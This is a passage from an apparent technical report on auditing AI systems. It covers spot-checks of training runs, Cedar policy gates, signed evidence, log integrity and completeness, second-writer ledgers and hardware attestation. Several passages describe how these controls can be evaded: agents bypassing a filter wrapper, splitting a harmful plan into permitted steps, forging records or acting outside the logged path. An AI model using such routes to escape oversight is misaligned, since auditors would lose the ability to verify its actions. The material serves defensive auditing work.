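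Spot checks have this weakness in general. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) studies companies that pay a provider to fine-tune a model, meaning to train it further on the companies' own data. The provider seals its records before the auditor randomly chooses which steps to repeat. Checking 10 of 200 steps catches a single bad step only 5% of the time, five bad steps 23% of the time and ten 41% of the time. Concentrating on steps with unusual statistics helps against some kinds of cheating. For a 90% chance of selecting an altered step, it cut audit time by 49% and 67% in two tests with altered learning rates, but added 38% when the provider had skipped updates that didn't look unusual. Xia and colleagues could work out how many steps to check for that 90% chance only because they knew which steps they had altered, which a real auditor wouldn't know.

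If the developer knew in advance which steps the auditor would check, it could do only those honestly. *SciCheck* (2026) therefore has the developer commit to its checkpoints first, then draws the sample using randomness that didn't exist before the commitment, such as the hash of the next block on a blockchain.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) comes much closer to a usable check for undeclared data. Its software fingerprints the weights and the data at every update, chains the records together and repeats a random 1% of updates. On models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters, it detected added, removed and substituted data almost every time once the amount was large enough for effective poisoning. Training took at most 19% longer in the main multi-GPU tests. However, the attacks were spread evenly through the run, which favours random checks. The practical version also assumes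 that the developer can't forge or alter a protected program running on the developer's own machine. Since the data fingerprints match exact text, a paraphrase of a forbidden document would presumably pass.

Repeating a training step exactly is difficult because computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum can change the result. Rounding to three digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. Different chips add in different orders, so an auditor who gets slightly different weights can't immediately tell whether the cause is rounding or tampering. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) fixed the order of every operation and released a 1.6-billion-parameter model whose training steps anyone can repeat bit for bit on ordinary hardware. Training cost about five times as much as it would with standard optimised software. No single auditor can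 feasibly repeat the whole run, so the design relies on many volunteers each checking a few steps, and it requires the developer to publish all the data.

Zero-knowledge proofs could avoid that disclosure. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes how they can show that each update used the committed data and weights, and how developers can combine the proofs for every step into one certificate. But Liu and Sharma think these methods are usually too slow to be practical. They cite a system that takes just under a second per update for a model of only 10 million parameters.

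All of these methods compare the training run with what the developer declared. Xia and colleagues leave harmful data that the provider declared out of scope, and Donaghy and colleagues say that their audit doesn't remove a model's biases. If the bank's model learned from twenty years of the bank's decisions, and those decisions favoured the first postcode, the training run could still pass every check.

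## Claims about policies and controls: which rules were applied

"We applied version 12 of our lending policy to this decision" can mean any of four things:

- The policy existed: version 12 was in force on the day of the decision.
- The model received it: the text of version 12 was in the prompt.
- A control enforced it: the software gate evaluated the rule and could stop an approval that broke it.
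- The outcome complied: version 12 allows the decision that the bank sent out.

Each of these claims can be true without the others. A model can ignore a policy in its prompt, a gate can evaluate a rule correctly without blocking anything, and a bank with no gate can make a compliant decision by luck.

Dated documents can show that the policy existed, especially if the bank published a digest of the text when the policy took effect. A log of the prompt can show that the model received the policy. But neither record shows whether the decision followed the rule, and running the model again only produces another answer. Claims about enforcement and compliance are easier to check if a machine can evaluate the rule. An auditor who has the rule and the recorded facts can re-evaluate the rule and compare the result with what the gate decided and what the bank did. This doesn't work for semantic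 rules, which depend on what a text means.

### A policy in the prompt

Putting a policy in the prompt reduces violations. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in simulated software environments, using requests designed to make them break a policy. In each violation, the agent used a permitted tool in a forbidden way, such as making a transfer above a limit. Without the policy in the prompt, Claude Sonnet 5 violated it in 98.5% of these episodes. With the policy in the prompt, the rate fell to 14.8%, or 13.2% in a second set of scenarios. The model also rejected about 9% of legitimate requests. Ordinary loan applications would presumably cause fewer violations, but the prompt log would be the same whether or not the model followed the policy.

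Prompts work less well when the model lacks the facts it needs to apply the rules. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) reports an experiment that gave models an organisation's general rules but withheld those facts. Violations fell from 286 to 122 of the 300 risky cases (41%). A bank's model would have the same difficulty applying a rule against lending to directors' relatives if it didn't know who those relatives were.

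*From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls such instructions "Pretty Please" policies and advises against relying on them where a hard mechanism is available. They are common, though. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), 5 of 14 policy layers in production systems depend on the model following its prompt.

A second model can act as a guard that screens an agent's actions for policy violations. Shang and colleagues trained one for an agent that hadn't seen the policy, and violations got through in about 8% of the episodes designed to cause them. This guard is a control outside the agent, but an auditor who re-ran it would only get the guard's output again, which could be wrong. An auditor can determine definitively whether an action followed a rule only if someone has written the rule as code.

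### The 43% rule as code

A policy engine is a program that takes a request and a set of rules and returns a decision. Amazon's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), developed Cedar, an open-source language for writing such rules. AWS customers can place a gateway between an agent and its tools that checks each request against Cedar rules, according to AWS's March 2026 announcement, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*.

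Cedar rules determine whether someone may take an action, so the bank's rule is about approving a loan:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"approveLoan", resource);

forbid (principal, action == Action::"approveLoan", resource)
when { context.monthlyPayments * 1200 > context.annualIncome * 43 };
```

The permit rule allows approvals in general, and the forbid rule blocks those over the limit. Cedar has no division and does arithmetic only on whole numbers, so the bank has to rewrite the condition payments × 12 / income > 43/100 as payments × 1,200 > income × 43.

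For the refused applicant, 1,950 × 1,200 = 2,340,000 and 52,000 × 43 = 2,236,000, so the forbid condition is true. According to Cedar's documentation, the engine denies a request if any forbid rule is true. Otherwise, it allows the request if any permit rule is true and denies it if none is. Here, the engine returns Deny and lists the forbid rule as the reason. With an income of 56,000, the right-hand side is 2,408,000, so the forbid condition is false and the result is Allow.

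Writing the rule as code also settles details the English text may leave open, such as rounding. At an income of 54,000, the ratio is 43.3%. An officer who rounds to the nearest whole percent would approve the loan, but this rule forbids it.

The two rules contain a trap, however. Suppose a software fault delivers the income as text instead of a number. Multiplying text causes an error, and Cedar skips any rule that produces an error. The forbid rule drops out, the general permit rule still applies, and the bank approves a loan it should have refused. Cedar's designers chose this behaviour so that one faulty new rule couldn't suddenly block every request to an application. The bank can avoid the trap by adding a condition to the permit rule as well:

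```
when { context.monthlyPayments * 1200 <= context.annualIncome * 43 }
```

Both rules then fail on an unreadable income, so nothing permits the loan. The engine's response lists the rules that failed, and an auditor should check the log for such errors.

The source of the gate's facts also matters. An example in AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* combines a customer's tier, which comes from a login token that the model can't alter, with an order quantity that the model supplies. If the bank's model supplied the income and wrote 56,000 instead of 52,000, the gate would correctly apply the rule to the wrong figure. A gate that reads the income directly from the application is safer.

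Because Cedar rules are simple enough to express as mathematical formulas, software can compare two versions of a policy across all possible requests. In one of AWS's examples, an added condition appears to tighten a discount policy but allows an order of 73 limited-edition items that the old version blocked. The bank could use such a comparison to support a claim that version 12 is never more lenient than version 11, without sampling any loans.

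### Evaluating the rule again

Nian and colleagues note that tools that block actions as they happen typically don't let auditors check compliance later from the recorded evidence. To re-evaluate a decision, an auditor needs the exact rules applied, the facts as the tool received them, and the result, including any errors.

The facts must also include the time of the decision if a rule depends on it. One of AWS's sample rules forbids refunds more than 90 days after an order. If an auditor re-ran that rule a year later using the current date, it would wrongly reject refunds that had been on time.

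*Faramesh* (2026) describes a control system for agents that records enough about each decision to evaluate it again without re-running the model. It can also evaluate old requests under a different policy. A bank could use this to see how many of the requests it approved in July would have been refused under a draft version 13 of its policy.

Some records allow only a weaker check. *Brain API* (2026) compares its detailed decision record with an ordinary log that holds one proposal and one verdict. The paper lists six questions an auditor might ask, all of which can be answered from the detailed record but only two from the log. An auditor can also re-derive the system's choice from the detailed record alone by taking the highest-ranked option that passed the policy. But this check appears to assume that the recorded passes are correct. If the engine wrongly passed an option, the check would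 repeat the mistake, so the auditor would still need the rules and the original facts to detect it.

Rules that depend on earlier decisions are harder to re-evaluate. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, points out that existing engines evaluate each request separately. If an agent reads a confidential file and ten minutes later sends a message outside the company, these engines can't connect the two events by themselves. An application can supply that history with each request, but Tallam considers this a poor workaround and proposes an engine that tracks the session. With either approach, the auditor needs a record of the history the engine used.

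Even if re-evaluation gives the same result, the gate's decision may have had no effect. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes a setting in which the engine evaluates rules on real requests and logs the results, but the gateway doesn't act on them. Customers can apply the setting to one rule or to the whole engine, and the engine's setting takes precedence. A bank's log could therefore contain a correct Deny for a loan that the bank still paid out. To support a claim that the rules were enforced, the auditor needs to know which mode was in force at each decision. The auditor can check compliance by comparing the gate's results with the loans that the bank paid.

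### Signed facts before the action

Salfeld-Nebgen's proposal, mentioned earlier for its signed evidence, combines such a rule with a procedure for gathering the facts. For an agent that wants to release new software, it works as follows:

1. The agent declares what it intends to do. A central service, the hub, returns a random identifier for this one action and a list of the evidence it requires. The agent has no authority to release the software itself.
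2. The agent collects signed facts from three separate authorities: the testing system, the code-review system and the security scanner. Each signature covers the facts, the identifier and an expiry time.
3. The hub checks the signatures against keys registered in advance. It also confirms that every identifier matches, that nothing has expired and that no evidence is missing.
4. The hub evaluates a Cedar rule. The tests must have passed and covered at least 80% of the code, at least two reviewers must have approved it, and there must be no unresolved comments or serious vulnerabilities. The hub refuses anything that the rule doesn't permit.
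5. If the rule permits the release, the hub carries it out or gives the agent a narrow permission to do so. It adds the decision and the signed evidence to a log in which later entries depend on earlier ones, so altering an old entry invalidates those after it.

Anyone with access to the log and the public keys can repeat the checks in steps 3 and 4 without knowing how the agent reasoned. Salfeld-Nebgen compares this with controlled prescriptions, which require a valid licence and a check for drug interactions, but no examination of the doctor's thinking.

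The paper offers a proof-of-concept implementation and worked examples but no measurements. The software example contains a small error. The testing system reports coverage of 94.2%, and the rule requires `coverage >= 80`. Cedar's `>=` accepts only whole numbers, so unless the hub converts the figure first, the comparison would fail and the hub would refuse a release that meets every requirement, which is safer than wrongly allowing one.

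Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges several limits. A signed fact can be false, as with the out-of-date payroll file. The organisation can also write a wrong policy, which the hub would still enforce. If the bank typed 34% instead of 43%, every resulting wrongful refusal would pass re-evaluation. The declared intent may not be the real one. An agent could split a harmful plan into steps that are each permissible, much as a doctor can write a formally valid prescription for an illegitimate purpose. The organisation must also decide which actions to govern, and gathering evidence from several services may be too burdensome for routine ones.

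Lenders would face a further difficulty because the procedure is designed to justify going ahead. If the bank applied it only to approvals, it could refuse a loan just because the payroll company's server was down. The log would have to distinguish that refusal from one based on a ratio of 45%, or the applicant might receive the wrong reason.

### Proving compliance without showing the data

An auditor normally has to see the facts to re-evaluate a rule, but the bank may not want to reveal an applicant's income to everyone who checks its decisions. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) proposes attaching to each action a proof that the action meets a formal policy. If the proof is zero-knowledge, an auditor can check it without seeing the income.

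The method first turns the policy into arithmetic, with 0 meaning true and any positive number meaning false. "A equals B" becomes (A − B)², which is 0 only if the two are equal. "And" becomes addition, because a sum of non-negative numbers is 0 only if all of them are 0. "Or" becomes multiplication, because a product is 0 if either factor is 0. A check that a number lies within a range gives 0 if it does and 1 if it doesn't.

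Suppose the bank may approve a loan only under version 12 of its policy, and only if the debt ratio is within the limit or an officer has granted an exception. Let v be the version, let r be 0 if the ratio is within the limit and 1 if it isn't, and let e be 1 if there is an exception and 0 if there isn't. The policy becomes

(v − 12)² + r × (e − 1)² = 0.

For an applicant at 45% with no exception, the left-hand side is 0 + 1 × 1 = 1, so the bank can't produce a valid proof for an approval. An exception changes the left-hand side to 0 + 1 × 0 = 0.

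Gabbay's certificate includes the proof and identifies the policy, the proposed action, the public data and the settings needed to check the proof. The system that receives the request checks the certificate before acting, so the bank's payment system could reject any loan without a valid certificate.

The proof shows that some hidden data exists that satisfies the formula. If nothing ties the hidden income to the applicant, the bank could use any income that satisfies the formula. The formula therefore has to include that tie, for example by requiring the income to match a figure signed by the payroll company. Gabbay warns that the certificate doesn't prove that the policy was well chosen, that the software translating it into arithmetic has no bugs, or that anyone governed the proof settings properly. The paper outlines the method and leaves performance measurements to future work. For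 now, if the auditor is allowed to see the applications, re-running the Cedar rule is much simpler.

### Proof that a filter ran

People who use an AI agent over the internet usually can't tell whether its operator runs the advertised safety filter. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a trusted execution environment. A public wrapper program containing the filter, or guardrail, starts inside this isolated area, and the hardware records the program's fingerprint. The operator then loads the private agent, and all its inputs and outputs pass through the wrapper. With each response, the user can get a signed statement containing the program's fingerprint and a hash of the input and response. The user compares this fingerprint with the published code's, without seeing the agent's private instructions.

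The researchers built this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on AWS hardware. They altered the filter's code in 10 trials, the signed statement in 100 and the response in 100, and verification caught every change. Running inside the protected area made the filters and the agent's responses 25% to 38% slower, and signing added about a tenth of a second. Hosting cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the $0.0104 for an ordinary small server. Over a 30-day month, that is about $138 instead of $7.50.

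The content filter was much less reliable than the proof. Its recall on unsafe text was 0.54, meaning that it missed 46% of the unsafe examples. The agent's response to a message the filter missed could still carry a valid proof that the filter ran. About 41% of the texts the filter flagged as unsafe were safe.

A more accurate filter would not fully solve the problem. The filter's code is public, so a dishonest operator can practise against it until harmful text gets through. The private agent isn't part of the measured program, so it might also exploit a flaw in the wrapper to avoid the filter. In these experiments, the model that classified the text ran on an outside service, so the hardware attestation covered only the code that called the model. Jin and colleagues leave users to decide whether to trust such services, and warn operators not to advertise the result as proof of safety.

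The method gives good evidence for the narrow claim that a particular program, including its filtering step, handled a particular response. To judge how much protection the filter provides, a reader also needs its error rates on similar text, including text written to fool it.

### Human approval as a control

An officer's sign-off is also a control, and its value as evidence depends partly on who records it. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, the only evidence for the 6 March email was a confirmation from the agent's own chat interface. The evidence for another email was much better. The authorization server recorded a user's approval at 10:02:11 for a particular recipient and attachment hash. Four seconds later, the mail gateway recorded delivery to that recipient and a matching hash that it had computed itself.

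The agent's own log can't establish that a person approved the action, because the agent or its software could write the same entry whether or not anyone clicked "confirm". An auditor can tell the two cases apart using records from an independent server, provided that the agent can't act through the user's account.

The grant also has to cover the exact action. For a loan refusal, it could name the applicant and the decision and include a hash of the assessment the officer saw. If someone changed the assessment after the sign-off, the hash would no longer match, but a general entry such as "officer approved" would still look valid.

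Neither kind of record shows what the approver understood. The server's grant shows that someone using the officer's account approved a specific refusal, but that person may not have read the assessment. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people overseeing high-risk systems be able to understand the system's limitations and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Zhao and colleagues point out that a confirmation log is not evidence of this understanding or awareness. The Article 14 duties apply from 2 December 2027 for one main group of high-risk uses.

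Asking for more approvals may not help. AWS warns of "approval fatigue", and Zhao and colleagues suggest approving well-defined batches because approving every action separately may encourage automation bias, though neither provides data. But when an officer approves 200 refusals with one click, the click is little evidence that the officer considered each applicant.

Other evidence can at least test the quality of the review. If an officer signed off 300 refusals in an hour, an average of 12 seconds each, a claim of careful review is hard to believe. Longer times would be consistent with careful review but wouldn't prove it. The bank could also plant errors in test applications and report how many its officers caught. That would measure how well they review without relying on their own account of what they understood.

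### Design and operation

Auditors distinguish between a control's design and its operation. A control is well designed if it would prevent or catch violations when working as described. It operated effectively if it worked that way throughout the audit period. SOC 2 reports therefore come in two types. A Type 1 report covers design on a particular date, while a Type 2 report also covers operation over a period.

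Zhao and colleagues apply similar reasoning to agents. In their example, the agent's configuration includes an approval step for emails. This gives some information about what the agent could do, but the configuration contains no record of any emails, so the claim about March's emails remains undecidable.

Suppose the bank's gate handled 9,000 applications from July to September, spread evenly over the 92 days. For three days in August, an engineer switched it to LOG_ONLY to investigate a fault. An auditor who examined the settings on 30 September would find a well-designed gate with the correct rule. If the auditor also tested 60 randomly chosen decisions from the quarter, the sample would have a 14% chance of including none from those three days.

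The auditor could instead re-evaluate all 9,000 decisions. Computing time is unlikely to be an obstacle, because Tallam's test engine takes less than 10 microseconds per decision and would finish in under a tenth of a second. Comparing the results with the loans the bank paid out would reveal every recorded approval over the limit. But if no applicant was over the limit during those three days, every outcome would comply even though the control was off. To find the lapse, the auditor needs the history of changes to the gate's settings.

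That history matters most for software with fixed rules. Between changes, such a gate should treat identical requests the same way, so the auditor can concentrate on who was able to change the rules or the mode, and when they did. Officers can become less careful over the course of a day, so the auditor needs to sample their approvals across the whole period. A guard that is itself a language model needs both kinds of testing, because its operator can replace the model and even an unchanged model may answer the same request differently.

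## Whether the record is complete

An auditor who re-evaluates all 9,000 of the bank's logged decisions learns nothing about a decision the bank never logged. A "tamper-proof" log offers at most integrity, which means that nobody has altered the record since it was written. It does not ensure that the record is complete, with every event of the relevant kind included.

### A log with three entries

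Suppose the bank's log contains three decisions:

1. Application 101: refused
2. Application 102: approved
3. Application 103: refused

In a hash chain, each digest covers both an entry and the digest before it. If H is the hash function, then

h₁ = H(entry 1)

h₂ = H(entry 2, h₁)

h₃ = H(entry 3, h₂)

The bank signs h₃, a short digest that protects the whole log against tampering by outsiders. If someone later changes entry 2 to "refused", h₂ and therefore h₃ change, and h₃ no longer matches the signed value.

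Signing the last hash doesn't protect the log against the bank, which holds the signing key. The bank could change entry 2, recompute h₂ and h₃, and sign again. It could also delete entry 3 and sign h₂ instead. To prevent this, the bank can give h₃ to another party, such as the regulator, as soon as it computes the hash. A rewritten or shortened log won't match this copy, which is called a checkpoint.

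Suppose the bank also refused a fourth applicant that day, but its system recorded no entry for the refusal. The three entries, the digests, the signature and the regulator's checkpoint are the same as if the fourth applicant had never applied, so every check passes. Consecutive application numbers would reveal the gap only if someone other than the bank assigned them.

Nian and colleagues grade the integrity of an agent's records on a four-level scale:

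| Level | Protection |
|---|---|
| 0: None | Anyone with access can change entries undetected. |
| 1: Append-only | Nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no cryptography binds them. |
| 2: Hash-chained | Changing one entry breaks the links after it. |
| 3: Signed | Outsiders can verify entries without relying on the original system. |

Reaching the highest level adds little delay. Nian and colleagues cite a program called Aegis that intercepts an agent's tool calls, checks them against policy and produces signed, hash-chained records. Over 1,000 calls, the whole check, including the signing, added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, compared with 1 to 30 seconds for a typical model response.

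Nian and colleagues measure completeness separately from the scale, as the share of policy-relevant actions that appear in the record. Calculating this share requires knowing how many such actions took place. A researcher may know this, but an auditor can't determine it from the log alone.

### Two histories, one log

Zhao and colleagues prove that no one can tell from a log alone whether it is complete. They assume that the audited party writes its own records and may leave actions out, but never invents any. They also assume that independent writers, such as a mail gateway that another team runs, accurately record whatever passes through them. A rule for reaching verdicts about a claim is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false.

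If the claim is true in one possible history and false in another, but both leave identical records, the rule must return the same verdict for both because it uses only the records. The only sound verdict is then "undecidable", since "supported" would be wrong in the history where the claim is false and "contradicted" would be wrong in the one where it is true.

Suppose the claim is that the bank had a permitted ground for every refusal. In one possible history, the bank refused only applications 101 and 103, both on permitted grounds. In another, it also refused the fourth applicant without a permitted ground and didn't log it. The log is the same in both histories, so no sound rule can return "supported" from it. The same is true of any log that only the audited party writes, because the party could always have left out a violation. Signatures, hash chains and checkpoints don't help, because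 an action that was never logged doesn't change them.

Assuming that the audited party never invents entries is generous. If it could invent them, more histories would be possible, and support would be even harder to establish.

The proof demands certainty, while accountants arguably need only persuasive evidence. An accountant who had inspected the bank's software, and had good evidence that the bank ran it unmodified, might reasonably conclude that every decision passed through the logging code. Zhao and colleagues allow for this kind of evidence, since they describe a second record as one way to rule out unrecorded violations. But the accountant would still rely on evidence from outside the log.

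A second record may also be incomplete. If the agent can send email without going through the gateway, the gateway's log can be missing emails, just as the agent's can.

### The March emails

In the email example from Zhao and colleagues, a firm claims that a person approved every email with an attachment that its agent sent outside the firm in March. The agent's task involved only one outside lawyer, but its configuration allowed it to email any domain. The configuration doesn't show what the agent sent, so it can't verify the firm's claim on its own.

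For one email, the logs of the agent, the authorization server and the gateway all agree, so the email met the policy. To support the claim about March, the auditor would have to match every other delivery this way. Another email has no grant, which contradicts the claim if the server's log is complete. A third was sent during the hour for which the firm lost the server's log, so the auditor can't tell whether it met the policy. The agent's entry doesn't help because it doesn't identify a grant and lacks the identifier that links entries across logs.

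In the final case, the agent's log is signed and hash-chained, and passes verification. It lists three external emails with attachments, but the gateway shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the extra email outside its logged path, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The server has no grant matching the extra email, but the auditor can't call this a violation by the agent without a record of who sent the email, such as an identifier for the program that connected to the gateway.

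### Records that agents' software writes

The software that runs an agent, called its harness, passes messages between the model and its tools, and usually also writes the record. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three keep an append-only log that the software writes about itself, one of them with a checksum, and the other 13 keep no such log. These findings come from a language model that read the source code and had to cite a file and line for each verdict. A model from a second company also found no framework that qualified, but people did not check this particular result.

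To test hash chains, the researchers made one harness keep a false record during 28 runs. In half of the runs, the harness left out something the model had written, and in the other half it added something the model had not written. The hash chain verified all 28 times because the harness computed it over the false record.

Records can also be incomplete even when no one has tampered with them. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, rejects a model reply that contains several tool calls, or a call with an argument it doesn't accept, and records neither the reply nor the rejection. This happened in 19 of its 28 runs with one model. Of the 365 unaltered records the researchers checked, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those 33 came from SWE-agent.

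### Careful reading is not enough

Dai and colleagues then tested whether readers could spot a false record. They copied 115 records from coding tasks, made one change to each copy, and gave the originals and altered copies to readers separately.

| Reader | Altered copies judged altered | Unaltered originals judged altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
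| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People (majority of three; altered and original) | 37% | 10% |

Claude Sonnet 5 arguably performed best, but it missed half of the alterations. Gemini caught more of them but also flagged about two in five of the unaltered records. At these rates, if 10 records in 1,000 were altered, Gemini would flag about 424, and only 8 or 9 of those would be altered. The researchers had screened the alterations to make sure they were hard to spot, so the models would probably do better with more obvious ones.

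Omissions were especially hard to detect. When asked directly whether a record was faithful, Claude Sonnet 5 doubted 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply and 5 of 13 faithful ones. DeepSeek doubted 8 of 14 with a missing reply and 11 of 14 faithful ones.

With the records, the three models still correctly identified the software fault in 74% to 91% of runs, compared with at most 17% from the final code alone. But they overestimated the share of their citations that rested on more than the agent's own words by 18 to 55 percentage points. An auditor who asks a language model to review an agent's log may therefore get a correct account of what went wrong, along with unjustified confidence in the log.

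### Comparing two records

Dai and colleagues also kept a second record, or ledger, outside the harness. A separate process logged every message between the harness and the model, every program the agent started and every file it changed. A comparison program then checked the two records against each other. Anything that appeared only in the ledger had been omitted from the harness's record, and anything that appeared only in the harness's record had been added or changed.

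In the strictest test, the researchers fixed the comparison rules before making 84 runs with GPT-5.5. The comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and wrongly flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. It also reported missing items in 15 of the unaltered records, but these were real gaps left by SWE-agent. With only 84 unaltered records, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3.5%, at 95% confidence.

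In an earlier test, the comparison caught 109 of 115 alterations, but it also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records under the exceptions that the researchers had listed in advance. Most of these false alarms had one cause, and further exceptions reduced their number to 1. Anyone who adopts the method for a new type of log should expect to adjust the exceptions somewhat.

The researchers also tried to defeat the comparison by having a model that knew the rules write 100 false additions over two rounds. The original rules missed 35 of them, all because of the same gap. A one-line fix made after the first round caught all 50 additions in the second, but it also flagged 2 of 21 unaltered records from one harness.

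In another test, the harness gave the model the same false test results that it put in its record, so the log of messages contained them too. The log of programs exposed the false results in all 11 runs where they occurred, because it recorded that the tests had failed. However, that log recorded whether the last program in a run succeeded but not its full output, so the comparison could miss a change to that output.

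These tests all used coding tasks of at most seven minutes, on five harnesses and under one operator. The bank's lending system would need its own ledger and comparison rules, and might perform better or worse.

### What a second writer costs

A second record can create a second copy of personal data. A ledger like the one Dai and colleagues built would hold every prompt and reply, including each applicant's income and debts. Zhao and colleagues recommend keeping only the fields that the decision rule needs, with limits on access and retention. For example, the company that mails the bank's letters could keep just an application number, a date and the type of letter to check that every refusal is in the log. That record would reveal little about applicants, but nobody could use it to check a claim about their debt ratios.

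Dai and colleagues needed only about 230 lines of code for the comparison, plus 15 to 26 for each record format. Their ledger took up 2.78 times as much space as the records it checked, although 1.08 times would have been enough. It is harder to make sure that nothing bypasses the second writer. In the strictest test, the researchers confined each run to a network whose only exit was the logging program. The bank would have to do something similar for every route by which a decision can reach an applicant, including calls from its own staff.

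Someone also has to match the records entry by entry, because two records can have the same total but different entries. If the bank's log and the mailing company's list both show 1,000 refusals, there could still be 12 letters with no log entry and 12 log entries with no letter.

A second writer must also be one that the person checking the record can trust. In the email example, the firm's own identity and IT teams run the authorization server and the gateway. Their logs could satisfy a manager who is checking the team behind the agent, but a regulator would still have to trust the firm. Dai and colleagues faced the same problem because they ran their own ledger, so they retrieved the model provider's copies of all 708 model calls from the GPT-5.5 runs. Every copy matched the ledger byte for byte. A bank that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can't make this check, because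 no outside provider has copies of the calls.

Sometimes there is no second record. If the bank's system discards an application without replying, the mailing company has nothing to record. Complaints from applicants or planted test applications might expose the problem, but neither would show how often it happens. The bank should then make a narrower claim, such as "every refusal letter sent from July to September has a log entry", rather than claim that the log contains every application.

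### Receipts from the other side

The organisation that receives an agent's request is often well placed to be the second writer. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes a system called Sello in which that organisation signs a receipt. If the bank's agent requested an applicant's credit history, it would work as follows:

1. The agent presents an access token that contains the bank's public encryption key. The token's issuer has signed it, so the agent can't substitute another key.
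2. The credit bureau answers or refuses the request. It writes a receipt with the type of action, the result, the time, and hashes of the request and the response.
3. The bureau encrypts the receipt so that only the bank can read it, signs it, and publishes it in an append-only public log. Independent witnesses also sign the state of that log.
4. The bank searches the log for receipts linked to its token, checks the signatures and decrypts the contents.

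Neither the agent nor its operator can forge the bureau's signature. These receipts include a hash of the response, unlike those in Chueayen's draft. Creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds on a laptop, excluding the time to send it to a public log.

Figuera acknowledges that the receipts don't prove that the record is complete. An agent that contacts no participating service generates no receipts, and a dishonest service could issue false ones or none. The public log could also return 10 receipts when 20 exist, and all 10 would pass every check. The owner could guard against this by downloading the entire log or by using several logs. Anyone can see a digest of the token and which service signed a receipt, so the system also leaks some information about who deals with whom.

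Receipts would work better for payments, emails and data requests than for a loan refusal, which the bank can decide without contacting anyone. If the bank holds the decryption key, an auditor needs the bank's cooperation to read the receipts, though an auditor with the token can still count them. The largest obstacle is that services have little reason to issue receipts, and none did when Figuera wrote in May 2026.

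### Logging duties in the EU

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. According to the fuller text in Springlex's *Article 12 Record-keeping* (2024), the logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system once it is on the market, and monitoring its operation by the organisation that uses it.

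Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* page, those logs must record when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. For other systems, it doesn't specify which records would settle a claim, who should write them, or whether anyone must compare them with a second record. A bank could apparently comply with a log that only it writes.

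An amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties. According to the Future of Life Institute, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I. Annex III includes credit assessment, as the National Law Review notes, so the bank's lending system would probably have to comply from December 2027.

Two standards will supply more detail. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, explains that ISO/IEC 24970 is the international standard for the technical side of AI logging, while the European standard prEN 18229-1 connects that work to the Act. Companies that follow the European standard would be presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. Neither standard is final. ISO/IEC 24970 has been in its final-draft stage since the spring, and its last recorded change of status was on 28 August 2026.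 ISO appears not to have published it yet. The European standard was still awaiting approval in late September.

The contents list of the European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has headings for the events to log, storage and retention, and log protection, but none for a second record. Zhao and colleagues suggest that official guidance ask organisations to name a second writer to record each type of consequential action, and to compare the two records routinely.

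## Claims about computation: which model ran, and on what

A log with an entry for every application can still list the wrong model. The `model` field in Chueayen's receipts is only a label that the issuer fills in. If the bank rents its language model from another company, that company could save money by sending some requests to a smaller model, and the bank's records would look the same.

The wrong computation can also run by accident. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) mentions a bug at Anthropic that stopped its service from choosing the most likely next words and went undetected for weeks. The paper also cites tests of companies that serve the open model Kimi K2, in which some companies scored only 61% to 72% on a rough measure of similarity to a reference version.

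The exact claim is that the program f, using the weights W, produced the output y from the input x, or y = f(W, x). The provider publishes a commitment to W beforehand so that it can't swap the weights later. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) adds a random seed r, which gives y = f(W, x, r). Language models usually choose each word partly at random, and the seed fixes those choices. Someone other than the provider has to supply the seed. If a model recommends refusal 90% of the time, a provider that could keep trying new seeds would get an approval after ten tries on average, and every answer along the way would satisfy the equation.

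Hardware can sign for such a claim, the provider can prove it mathematically, or someone with the weights can run the model again.

### Hardware that signs for the program

Jin and colleagues used a trusted execution environment (TEE) to show that a safety filter ran. A TEE can also support a claim about y. The machine's operator can't read or change what is inside the TEE. The hardware computes a hash of the program f, called the measurement, and the program computes a hash of x and y together. The hardware signs both hashes with a key that the operator can't extract. The reader recomputes both hashes and checks the signature against the hardware company's certificate.

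The measurement covers the program but not anything it loads later. If the provider loads the weights as secret data, two different models produce the same measurement. To support a claim about W, the program must also hash the weights and include that hash in what the hardware signs.

The reader has to trust the company that made the chip, and often the cloud provider too. Jin and colleagues, for example, rely on Amazon's software to measure the code correctly and protect the signing keys. Researchers have also demonstrated physical attacks on such hardware. Song (2026) adds in *FlashProve-Next* that the method ties a provider to particular chips and does not work on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium.

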